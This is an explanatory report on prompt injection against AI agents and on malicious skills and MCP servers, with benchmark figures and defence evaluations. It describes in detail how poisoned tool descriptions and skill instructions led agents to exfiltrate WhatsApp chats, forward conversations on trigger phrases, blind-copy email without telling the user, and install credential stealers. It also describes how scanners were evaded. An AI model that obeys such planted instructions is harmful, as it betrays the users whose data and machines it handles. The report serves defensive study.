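| Fixed attacks, 37 mixed scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | not reported |
| Fixed attacks, 37 mixed scenarios | 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success | not reported |
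| Coding, original Shade | 200 per scenario | 9.26%; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 per scenario | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's graphical interface, Shade | 200 per scenario | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing, attacks written against Opus 4.7 | 10 per scenario | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The safeguards are classifiers that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browsing test adds a second classifier that can block the model's tool calls. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade in November, so the figures describe the previous version.

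Without safeguards, the success rate against this one model ranges from 0.07% to almost 57%. Which setting is most vulnerable also depends on the attacker. The fixed attacks worked best on graphical interfaces, with a success rate of 4.1% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding. Against Shade, coding did far worse. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had failed. By September, the stronger Shade was succeeding in all 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5, a newer model. The earlier attacks probably failed in good part because the attacker was limited.

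Anthropic calls the stronger Shade test highly permissive because the attacker trains on the same scenarios it then attacks. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and repeated failures may expose the attack. The browsing test instead favours the defender, because its attacks came from testing against an older model and nobody tuned them to Fable 5.1.

A safeguard against misuse by users also affected the coding results. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that looks for requests related to hacking and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger Shade test, the classifier passed on about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may well be more resistant, but the two groups of requests are not comparable because the classifier chose which ones to pass on. The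 fallback is still part of the agent doing the user's work, so the safeguard seems to have left users more exposed to injection.

Anthropic's models resisted the fixed attacks much better than their competitors. The attack success rate after 15 attempts was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without injection safeguards, while Anthropic understands that the others ran on public services that may have included some, so the comparison does not obviously favour Claude. However, the benchmark keeps changing. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave a 2.0% success rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The September figure was 4.8%, and by then the reported test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the hacking classifier's fallback was switched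 on.

### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who can send one email can usually send ten. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one does not change the odds for the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

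If *p*, the chance that one email succeeds, is 8%, ten emails all fail with probability 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%, so the attacker has about a 57% chance of at least one success.

Measured success rates usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. For Opus 4.5, where one attempt succeeds 4.7% of the time, the formula predicts about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but The Decoder reports 33.6% and 63%. The gap is larger in VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. One attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, so at least one of 200 independent attempts would be practically certain to succeed, but the measured rate was 78.6%.

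The main reason is that *p* is an average over scenarios that differ greatly. Suppose half of all scenarios are immune to an attacker's methods and each attempt on the other half succeeds 16% of the time. The average is still 8%, but after ten attempts the attacker has succeeded in about 41% of scenarios rather than 57%, and further attempts can never raise the figure above 50%. Anthropic's browsing test shows the same pattern. Of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1, 29 succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, those successes would have been spread across about 26 of the 110 scenarios, but they were concentrated in 10.

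Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure, as Shade does, is more likely to succeed on the next attempt, so the formula underestimates the risk. Repeating an identical email adds less risk, because the model is likely to respond to it in much the same way.

The expected number of agents compromised by a mass mailing is the number targeted (*n*) times the average chance of compromising each one (*p*), even when the attempts are not independent. At 0.1%, an email to a thousand agents would compromise one of them on average. Dependence can concentrate the harm, however. If all thousand agents run the same model with the same settings, the email may fail against all of them on most days and succeed against many of them on a single day.

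### Training models to ignore embedded instructions

Developers can train a model on tasks that contain planted instructions and reward it for finishing the user's task without following them. But it is hard to find enough good attacks to train on. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI automated the search with an attacking model called GPT-Red, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red whenever it found a prompt that made a defending model violate a higher-priority instruction, then used those prompts to strengthen GPT-5.6.

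One technique, called Fake Chain-of-Thought, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against Sol, a GPT-5.6 model. The name suggests text that imitates a model's own reasoning, which would exploit the confusion between roles that Ye and colleagues measured. The drop is a real gain against this technique, though the figures come from OpenAI's own test environments.

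Anthropic's models have also improved. In February, attacks on Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface reached a 78.6% success rate by the 200th attempt. In September, Shade succeeded in only 2 of 14 scenarios against Fable 5.1. The attackers may have differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the drop is large for seven months. The gains are uneven across models. The stronger coding attacker succeeded 19.47% of the time against Sonnet 5, compared with 90.93% against Opus 5, the larger model. The rate against Sonnet 5 roughly doubled, to 40.30%, when the model answered without first reasoning in writing.

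In Anthropic's separate audit of model behaviour, Fable 5.1 accepted claims of authorization that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Injection benchmarks would not necessarily detect this weakness. Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 on Gray Swan's fixed injections, which fits the conclusion of He and colleagues that the two kinds of resistance are separate.

The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 was based on a test in which attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 scenarios. In the 110 browsing scenarios that Anthropic reported in September, attacks on Opus 5 again all failed with safeguards on, but seven succeeded without them. OpenAI had admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* called it "far from a solved problem" when the company released Opus 4.5. Willison, writing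 about 6,000 failed email attacks on the OpenClaw assistant, accepts that training has made these attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failures do not rule out success by a more sophisticated attacker.

### Screening text before the model acts on it

A developer can also use a classifier to check each email, page or tool result before it reaches the agent. The classifier estimates whether the text contains an injected instruction, and the software can then block the text or warn the model about it. When a new kind of attack appears, the developer can update the classifier without retraining the model.

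Anthropic calls its versions prompt injection probes. The table shows their effect in the coding test with the stronger Shade, for models that reasoned before answering.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
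| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped four in five of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5. They stopped only about one in five for Sonnet 5, perhaps because the attacks that could mislead Sonnet looked least like attacks. But with 200 attempts, Shade still succeeded in almost every scenario. The probes would do much more to stop a criminal who sends the same email to everyone than to stop an attacker who keeps revising one for a particular target.

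OpenAI is sceptical of this approach, which it calls "AI firewalling". It reports that such systems do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because they often lack the context needed to detect a lie. As the fake DeBank site shows, a claim to be the official DeBank is harmless on the real site and fraudulent on a copy, even if the wording is identical. Zscaler's agent stopped making the mistake when it had the genuine site to compare, but a filter that reads one page at a time cannot make that comparison. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier, and false claims of authority got past the filters that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested.

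But many attacks are much less subtle than that. Text positioned off the screen and addressed to AI agents is suspicious whatever it claims, and a classifier can quickly reject it without interrupting the user. Filtering out crude attacks also leaves fewer for the model to resist. OpenAI argues against relying on filters alone, and the probe results are consistent with that argument.

Filters flag some legitimate messages as attacks. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an attack, and a filter catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary mail. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each attack it stops. A developer can reduce false alarms by making the filter less sensitive, but it will then miss some attacks, including those that most resemble ordinary mail.

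Tests with a fixed set of attacks can make any filter or trained model appear stronger than it is. Anthropic warns of this in its system card, citing research by Nasr and colleagues, who found in 2025 that attackers who adapt to a defence can bypass it. The company therefore combines its probes with the classifier that checks the model's tool calls, so that an attack has to get past the probes on the way in and the classifier on the way out. With both on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in the 110 browsing scenarios, the best result in Anthropic's set. However, that result is still statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in nearly 3% of scenarios, and these attackers had not adapted to either defence.

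## Malicious skills, tools and servers

A planted email affects an agent only if the agent reads it, and developers train models to treat what they read as information rather than instructions. An attacker who persuades a user to install a skill or connect an MCP server avoids both obstacles. The description of the skill or server is in the context from the start of every session. If a task seems to call for that skill or server, the model has good reason to follow its instructions, because the user added it for that purpose.

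A skill's scripts run with the user's privileges and can also do things the model would have refused to do. Removing the skill may not end the attack. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, describes skills that scheduled a recurring job on the user's computer, which kept the attacker's connection alive after the skill was deleted. An MCP server often runs on someone else's machine, where its code cannot reach the user's files, but its text still enters the model's context.

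### Instructions and scripts in skills

The simplest malicious skill contains no malicious code. Liu and colleagues, who searched two public registries for harmful skills in January 2026, found an email skill that told the agent to blind-copy messages to the attacker without asking the user's permission or mentioning the extra recipient. The agent would send the messages with its ordinary mail tool and the user's own login. Another skill, for the workplace chat service Slack, banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. A third was described as a way to make AI more truthful, but contained five separate passages meant to override the agent's other instructions.

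Other skills hide malicious code in a script. One calculator skill opened a reverse shell, a connection from the user's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the user's machine. The security company Koi (2026) found two skills for searching a prediction market that appeared to work as advertised, but one line among hundreds opened a similar connection whenever somebody ran a search.

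An attack can also be split between a skill's instructions and its scripts. Someone copied a legitimate 484-line skill for making presentations and added three lines that direct the agent to run a backup script, which uploads the user's files to the attacker's server. Both an instruction to back up files and a script that copies them are reasonable, so a reviewer would have to check where the copies go to find the attack.

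### Poisoned tool descriptions

An MCP server's author can attack an agent without supplying a harmful program, because the server's tool descriptions enter the model's context. *MCP Security Notification*, published by the security company Invariant Labs on 1 April 2025, warned that an attacker could put instructions in those descriptions and named this a tool poisoning attack. The poisoned text can affect the model's first decision, before the agent has called any tool, and the attack may work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool.

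Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the attack on an agent connected to two servers. One was trusted and let the agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day.

The description of the fact tool contained instructions for using the WhatsApp tool. Whenever the agent sent a message, it was to replace the recipient's number with another, supposedly belonging to a proxy that would forward the message. It was also to include the user's recent chats, supposedly so the proxy could confirm the user's identity. According to the description, the system would crash if the agent did otherwise, and the user did not need to know about any of this.

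Invariant Labs ran the attack in Cursor, a program for writing code with an AI agent. When the agent next sent a WhatsApp message, it sent the chat history to the attacker's number. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent this, because the agent had legitimate access to the decrypted messages. Sandboxing the attacker's server would not have helped either, because the agent never called the fact tool. The trusted server sent the chat history in response to a valid request that the agent had permission to make.

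Cursor asked the user to approve the message first, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like the single word "Hi". The stolen chats were further right in the same message, where the user would have had to scroll to see them.

A poisoned tool description can also take effect only when a trigger appears in the conversation. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that directs the model to forward the whole conversation once the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". An attacker could instead choose a trigger that suggests valuable data, such as text in the format of an access key. The agent would then behave normally in most conversations, so a short trial would probably miss the attack.

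Invariant Labs also got the same agent to disclose the user's contacts without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message that contained instructions. The researchers found this slightly harder, because their original wording failed and they had to begin the message with text that imitated the format of the tool's results. They suggest that models may give tool descriptions more authority than tool results, and that descriptions occupy a more prominent place in the context.

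If they are right, benchmarks that plant text in emails and web pages will tend to underestimate this risk. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark for tool poisoning on real MCP servers, makes the related point that earlier tests placed the malicious text in a tool's output, which the agent receives only after making a call. Those tests did not measure how an agent responds to a poisoned description while it is still deciding what to do, so a model's low score on planted emails is not enough reason to trust it with an unknown server. The WhatsApp demonstration shows that the attack could work on the software of April 2025, but not how often it would.

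### Changes after approval

In the WhatsApp demonstration, the user approved the fact tool when the attacker's server described it only as returning a random fact. The server switched to the poisoned description the second time it was launched. Invariant Labs calls this switch a rug pull. Some agent software showed users the description at installation but did not notify them if it changed later. The attacker can make the switch for a few hours, or for certain users, which makes the attack hard to trace.

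Software could detect this switch by recording the description that the user approved and asking for approval again if it changes. That would not help if the component stays the same and the attacker changes something it links to. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how the security company AIR tried this kind of attack in June 2026 with a skill that took less than an hour to prepare.

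AIR's skill offered to interview users about their brand and then build them a web page with Google's design tool, Stitch. It directed the agent to consult the Stitch documentation first, treat it as the final authority, and install anything that was missing without bothering the user with technical details. Hoppe points out that a careful author would write much the same instructions for new software that changes often. The only thing wrong was the address given for the documentation, which led to a site that AIR controlled.

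AIR says the skill passed every check and entered popular marketplaces. AIR then changed what was on the site without having to change the skill, and the text reviewers had read already included the permission to install software. A reviewer could have caught the problem only by knowing or looking up where Google really keeps the Stitch documentation. Hoppe found the skill's instructions still available on GitHub in late September.

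At least one publisher used a similar design to make money. Unit 42 describes a skill called money-radar that offered financial advice to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering a question, the agent had to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site, each with a referral link that could earn the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the agent's recommendations at any time by editing the list. This involved no malware, and the user received what looked like impartial expert advice.

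### ClawHavoc

The largest early campaign used a much cruder pretext. In early 2026, Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw assistant. The researcher Oren Yomtov carried out the audit with an OpenClaw agent named Alex, which had been installing skills from ClawHub. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to belong to a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc.

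Each of these skills had professional-looking documentation with a prerequisites section. It listed another program as required, and gave a download for Windows and a command to run on a Mac. The Windows program could record what the user typed. The Mac command fetched Atomic Stealer, malware that steals saved passwords, browser data, access keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month.

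Many legitimate skills need other software, so the request was unremarkable. It could work on either the user or the agent. Koi describes a user who pastes the command into a terminal, while Unit 42 describes skills from the same wave that instructed the agent to decode and run the command itself. An agent that can run commands and has been told to finish the setup may not need the user's help to do so.

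The attackers spread their skills across subjects that would attract many users or wealthy ones. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools and 57 YouTube utilities. Another 29 had names similar to ClawHub's, to catch people who mistyped it. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, including some that claimed to scan for malicious skills. Koi's figures count listings, so they don't measure how many people installed a malicious skill or lost anything.

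### What ClawHub did next

OpenClaw responded in February by having VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, check every skill at publication (The Hacker News, 2026). VirusTotal compares the package with known malware and uses a language model to examine its instructions and scripts. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the model classifies as benign, blocks downloads of malicious ones, and keeps suspicious ones available with a warning. VirusTotal repeats the scan daily in case a clean skill has become harmful.

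OpenClaw warned users from the outset that a clean scan did not make a skill safe, and that a carefully worded instruction to the agent might get past the scanner. ClawHub added a second scanner, ClawScan. Even so, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked between February and May.

Two of the five posed as assistants for stock-market charts and used almost the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, but with a different server and password stealer. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other, even though Koi had publicly described the method three months earlier. A third skill delivered Atomic Stealer from a server that ClawHavoc had also used. The skill's author had added 22 megabytes of filler to one file, and many scanners skip very large files.

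The remaining two were money-radar and a skill called letssendit, which had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet. The operator planned to buy a new token cheaply before giving the agents any, then sell it once outside buyers mistook the agents' activity for real demand. VirusTotal's records of known malware would be of little use against such a skill, because the agent does the damage with ordinary payments.

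ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 does not state how many skills it examined, so the drop from hundreds of malicious skills to five cannot be used to measure how well the scanning worked. On 1 June, ClawHub announced a partnership with NVIDIA to screen skills. NVIDIA's analysis tool is to run on every skill, and each skill is to have documentation of what it does.

By then the problem extended beyond one marketplace. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported on research by the security company Zenity Labs into attackers who cloned existing skills and added code to steal credentials later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. That figure doesn't measure how many people lost credentials, and some users may have downloaded a copy before it turned harmful.

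Another campaign was still active in late November. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarises AIR's findings on TrojanPony, which had been spreading since July through supposedly improved copies of popular coding-agent skills. Each copy included a genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. When the updater ran, it loaded a malicious file the attacker had placed beside it, and that file installed a trojan to steal passwords and access keys.

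AIR counted 487 public code repositories that contained the malicious kit on 26 November. Of these, 413 were forks (copies of other repositories), so the total overstates the number of separate attacks. Twenty of the 487 belonged to a real developer whose stolen access token had let the attacker add the kit to trusted projects. Theft from one developer can therefore expose everyone who relies on that developer's work. One of the malicious skills was still listed on the directory skills.sh, with three independent security audits marked as passed.

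Koi, AIR and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to publicise alarming cases. But their central findings are fairly easy to check. Koi published the names of all 341 skills, and Hoppe traced AIR's experiment through records on GitHub.

### How common malicious skills are

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two registries that index skills stored on GitHub. They searched the skills for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads credentials or instructions hidden in comments, and used a language model to help search the written instructions. The search flagged 4,287 skills as possibly malicious.

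Many harmless programs also read credentials, so the researchers then ran every candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and watched which files it opened and where it sent data. Of the candidates, 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers examined each one and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. The registries later removed all 157.

Koi's rate for ClawHub was more than 70 times as high.

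| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, two registries, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi, ClawHub, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | more than 10,700 | 824 | about 7.7% |

Most of the gap comes from ClawHavoc. Without it, Koi's first audit would have found six malicious skills, or about 0.2%, which is close to the rate in the other registries. One campaign can publish hundreds of near-identical skills in a short time, so a marketplace's share of malicious skills depends heavily on whether there has been a recent one.

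The standards of proof also differed. Liu and colleagues counted only skills that misbehaved in a 60-second test, and they describe 157 as a lower bound. They reviewed a tenth of the candidates the test had not confirmed, and 93.2% of that sample contained dormant triggers that had not fired during the test. Some of these skills could be attacks that the count leaves out, though a dormant trigger does not prove malice.

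### Data theft and control of the agent

Liu and colleagues found 632 vulnerabilities in the 157 skills, an average of about four each. They use "vulnerability" to mean a harmful technique that the skill's author included deliberately, rather than an accidental flaw. They found 84.2% of these in the written instructions and only 8.5% in executable code. The rest were in configuration files or elsewhere.

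These percentages show where the harmful content was but don't measure how it worked. A written instruction to download and run a program counts as part of the documentation, even though the program does the harm. The documentation contained 532 vulnerabilities, but only 209 vulnerabilities, in the documentation or elsewhere, were classed as manipulating the agent through instructions. At least 323 of those in the documentation must therefore have been something else, such as fetching remote code or collecting credentials. Software that inspects only a skill's scripts would miss most vulnerabilities of both kinds.

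Liu and colleagues divide most of the malicious skills into two types. A *data thief* downloads and runs external code, usually to collect credentials and send them to the attacker. An *agent hijacker*, such as the skill that secretly copied emails, uses instructions to override what the user or the agent's maker wants. They classified 110 skills as data thieves and 16 as agent hijackers. Another eight used both methods, and 23 used neither.

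The two methods appeared together less often than chance would predict. Of the 118 skills that ran remote code, eight (about 7%) also tried to override the agent's instructions, compared with 16 (41%) of the 39 that did not run remote code. This may be because an attacker whose program is already running on the user's computer has little need to persuade the model to do anything else.

It may also reflect the habits of a single publisher. One actor produced 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%), using a single template to imitate 85 brands. Every copy had the same 26 lines, including a promise that the user's credentials would never leave the machine and an instruction to download and run a remote program. The study's figures imply that at least 75 of the 110 data thieves came from this actor. The individual cases clearly show that two types exist, but their proportions could be quite different in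 a marketplace that this publisher had not reached.

Six skills that fit neither type attacked the software around the model. One changed the agent's settings to send every request meant for a Claude model to the attacker's server, which substituted another model and could record everything the user submitted. Another used hooks, which are commands that the agent's software runs automatically before or after each tool call, to copy the results to an outside server. Both attacks would expose the user's data even if the model behaved correctly.

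### Compared with npm packages and browser extensions

Much of this happened earlier on older marketplaces. Attackers on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, have long used misspelled names and packages that download their harmful code after installation. Thousands of browser extensions have secretly collected their users' data. Koi had been tracking such attacks on npm and in browser extensions before it examined ClawHub, where it saw the same pattern. A marketplace grows quickly, lets almost anyone publish and attracts imitations of whatever is popular.

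Liu and colleagues identify two differences. One is that a skill starts with all the user's privileges, so its author does not need to exploit a flaw to gain them. This distinguishes skills from browser extensions, which normally run within the browser's restrictions. The difference from npm packages is smaller, because their code also runs with the privileges of whoever starts it.

The other, more fundamental difference is who reads the documentation. People read an npm package's documentation, and a developer who found an instruction in it to hide something from the user would probably become suspicious. An agent that finds the same instruction in a skill's documentation may follow it. A skill's documentation is therefore part of the program, and its author can use it to attack someone without knowing how to program. Liu and colleagues compare the effort to writing a phishing email.

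They also argue that malicious skills became as sophisticated within three months as malicious browser extensions had over several years. They compare the skills with extensions from about 2012, judging sophistication by how many techniques each attack combined and how well it hid them. Some of that speed is unsurprising, since the attackers could reuse methods that had already worked elsewhere.

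The number of skills has grown even faster than the first counts suggested. Liu and colleagues repeated their collection later in 2026 and found more than 1.2 million skills, 12.6 times as many as in January. Koi had already concluded that manual review could not keep up with a marketplace of 2,000 skills.

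## Scanning third-party components for malicious content

Marketplaces with tens of thousands of skills rely on software to check them. A content scanner inspects a component and returns a verdict, such as benign, suspicious or malicious. It can examine every file in a skill, but a remote MCP server exposes only its tool descriptions and results.

*MALSKILLS* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing scanners match patterns in a component's files, use a language model to judge its text, or run it and record what it does. Many products combine these methods.

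### Pattern rules

A pattern scanner checks a component's files against a set of rules and lists the rules that matched, usually with a severity for each. One rule might match code that downloads a script and immediately runs it, and another, code that reads the settings where programs often keep access keys. More elaborate scanners also trace whether a value read from a password file later reaches a network request.

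These scanners are fast and have no language-model costs. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) timed three of them at two to eight seconds per skill. They always produce the same result for the same files, and a reviewer can see which rule matched.

Scanning rules match an operation regardless of its purpose. Liu and colleagues examined the false alarms of Skill Scanner, a tool from Cisco. Its rules reported code injection whenever a script called a common Python function for preparing text searches. They also flagged fake keys in test files as leaked credentials and routine cleanup commands as destructive.

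### A language model as judge

A scanner of this kind gives a language model the skill's instructions and scripts, along with a description of what to look for. The model returns a verdict and usually an explanation. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillLite, a scanner designed for small models that run on a company's own computers. Ordinary programs first collect the skill's security-relevant behaviour, such as access to sensitive files or connections to outside addresses. The model then works out the skill's purpose from its instructions and what that purpose would require. A skill that deploys software plausibly needs network access, while one that formats documents may not. Finally, the model compares these requirements with the collected behaviour and decides whether the differences suggest an attack.

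A scanner that uses a language model can assess written instructions, but the attacker wrote much of the text that the model has to judge. Li and colleagues describe a skill called oura-briefing, whose documentation said it would delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. Skill Vetter, one such scanner, rated the skill normal. The script had no confirmation step and deleted the files as soon as the researchers ran it. This could be careless programming rather than an attack, but Skill Vetter had access to the script and still gave a rating that matched the documentation.

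### Running the component with decoy credentials

A behavioural scanner has an agent use the component in an isolated environment containing decoy credentials, similar to the fake passwords and keys in the survey by Liu and colleagues. If a decoy appears in outgoing traffic, the component has probably tried to steal it. The scanner returns a verdict and a record of actions.

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) describes SkillDetonate, a detector that replaces the contents of sensitive files with unique markers. When the agent opens a private key, for example, it receives a marker instead. If the marker later appears in a message, the message must contain something from that file, even if the text passed through the model's context on the way. Because a skill might compress or encrypt the data, which would destroy the marker, SkillDetonate also records which program read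 the sensitive file and treats everything that program writes afterwards as sensitive.

The detector then applies two rules: a skill must not send sensitive data to an unapproved address, and it must not write outside approved folders or install programs from untrusted sources. When Ji and colleagues removed the tracking, detection barely changed, but the share of harmless skills flagged rose from 2% to 16%. Many useful skills read a sensitive file or contact a server, so the detector needs evidence that data went from one to the other.

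SkillSentry, which Li and colleagues published in August, addresses two further problems: a harmful action may happen only under certain conditions, and an agent may do something risky that has nothing to do with the skill. SkillSentry first searches the skill's files for actions that its advertised purpose would not require. For each one, it builds a test environment with the smallest decoy that might trigger the action. It then runs the same task four times, with and without the skill, and with and without the decoy.

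SkillSentry reports an action as a violation only if it was completed, happened only with the skill installed, matches something in the skill's files and was unnecessary for the task. If the test never reaches the suspected action, the result is "unresolved" rather than safe. When Li and colleagues ran skills without searching their files, they caught only 8% of the malicious skills in one benchmark and 4% in another.

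### Why written instructions defeat tools built for code

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of scanners. Its benchmark has 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from ClawHub and 27 from existing tools' test suites. The researchers generated the other 3,214 to cover kinds of attack that criminals have rarely used, and included each one only after it misbehaved in a test.

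Without a language model, Cisco's scanner caught 46.9% of the attacks in code but only 18.7% of those in written instructions. With a language model, it caught 96.5% and 83.1%. Attacks in code are easier to catch partly because a programming language has a limited number of ways to read a file or open a connection, and a rule can list the common ones. A person can ask for the same action in English in far more ways, and an agent will understand most of them.

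A longer list of phrases would not solve the problem, because harmless skills also assign the agent a role, tell it how to answer and have it install other software. VirusTotal (2026) calls the setup steps that users have learned to trust "a perfect social-engineering layer". Guo and colleagues conclude that a skill is usually malicious because what it asks for does not match what its advertised task requires. This mismatch can exist even when each line and file looks harmless on its own.

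Wang and colleagues describe an example attack spread over three files. A skill for fixing remote-access problems instructs the agent to assemble a diagnostic bundle. A settings file lists what goes into the bundle, including the user's cloud credentials, and a script uploads the bundle to a server. Support teams ask for diagnostic bundles, so each file looks fairly ordinary. A scanner has to connect all three to detect that the skill sends the user's credentials to a stranger.

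Combining a scanner for malicious code with a filter for prompt injection is not enough to separate malicious skills from harmless ones. Guo and colleagues tested pairs of existing tools. Some pairs caught every malicious skill when an alarm from either tool counted, but they also flagged nearly all the harmless ones. When both tools had to raise an alarm, the pairs with the fewest false alarms caught at most 5% of attacks. Neither tool checks whether a skill's code and instructions suit its purpose, and combining their results does not add that check.

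### Precision, recall and false alarms

A scanner's *recall* is the share of malicious skills that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless skills that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged skills that are malicious, so it depends on how common malicious skills are as well as on the scanner. The table gives recall and false-positive rates for six of the twelve configurations that Guo and colleagues tested.

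| Scanner | Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco with language model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco without language model | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Many malware scanners | 21.6% | 0.1% |

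No scanner did well at both catching attacks and leaving harmless skills unflagged. Scanners that used language models caught most attacks but also flagged many harmless skills that install software or request access keys. VirusTotal flagged only 4 of the 4,000 harmless skills, but the test favoured it because Guo and colleagues took those skills from ClawHub, where they had already passed screening that uses VirusTotal.

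VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9% when Guo and colleagues counted only the 703 real malicious skills. Most of those delivered conventional malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of that group. It caught only 9.1% of the real skills that stole credentials directly. A scanner's score therefore depends heavily on which attacks are in the test, and a tool that works well against current attacks may do badly if attackers change methods.

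A scanner can easily achieve high recall if false alarms don't matter. Li and colleagues tested NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, on malicious skills that they had disguised. In one set, it caught all of them but also flagged 80% of the harmless skills when run without a language model and 93% when run with one. Cisco's rules flagged nothing in the same set, harmful or harmless. SkillSentry caught 76% of the disguised skills with no false alarms. On another disguised set, it caught all the malicious skills but also flagged 18% of the harmless ones.

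Ji and colleagues disguised 1,613 real malicious skills, and their most effective method got the skills past each scanner they tested more than 90% of the time. But when Li and colleagues tried the same two methods on Cisco's scanner, run with a language model, it caught 76% of one group and 98% of the other, though it also flagged about 20% of harmless skills.

SkillDetonate did better in its designers' own tests, catching 97% of attacks on one benchmark, with a 2% false-positive rate, and 87% of real malicious skills. Both tests left out some difficult cases. The first excluded social-engineering attacks, and the second used only the 622 of 703 skills whose harmful effects the researchers could reproduce on one Linux machine.

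Most of the real skills that SkillDetonate missed did not misbehave during testing, because the test agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out. A different agent might have obeyed it, so a cautious test agent can make a skill seem safer than it is. Ji and colleagues suggest training a test agent to follow every instruction it is given in the sandbox.

### How much behavioural testing adds

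Liu and colleagues used both pattern rules and behavioural tests to count malicious skills, and report that the tests greatly improved precision. They ran Cisco's scanner without behavioural testing on all 98,380 skills in their collection. At most 1.1% of its alarms were correct, even assuming it caught all 157 skills they confirmed as malicious. They put the precision of their full method at 99.6%.

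These figures are not comparable because the first comes from a collection in which about one skill in 600 was malicious, and the second from a test set in which half were. The test set was also easy, because the same method had already confirmed its malicious skills, and its harmless skills had matched none of the suspicious patterns.

Other researchers got much worse results from the published software. On a benchmark of 200 skills, Wang and colleagues measured a precision of 47% and a recall of 9%. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average precision of 66% and an average recall of 36% on a different benchmark. Wang and colleagues point out that Liu's group built the software for a survey, not as a finished detector. The survey's results also depended on manual review, which rerunning the software does not reproduce.

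Recall is harder to establish because nobody knows how many malicious skills the survey missed. It left 4,130 of its 4,287 candidates unconfirmed. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of these and found that 93.2% had triggers that were still dormant after the 60-second test, 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session to work, and 4.9% were legitimate security tools.

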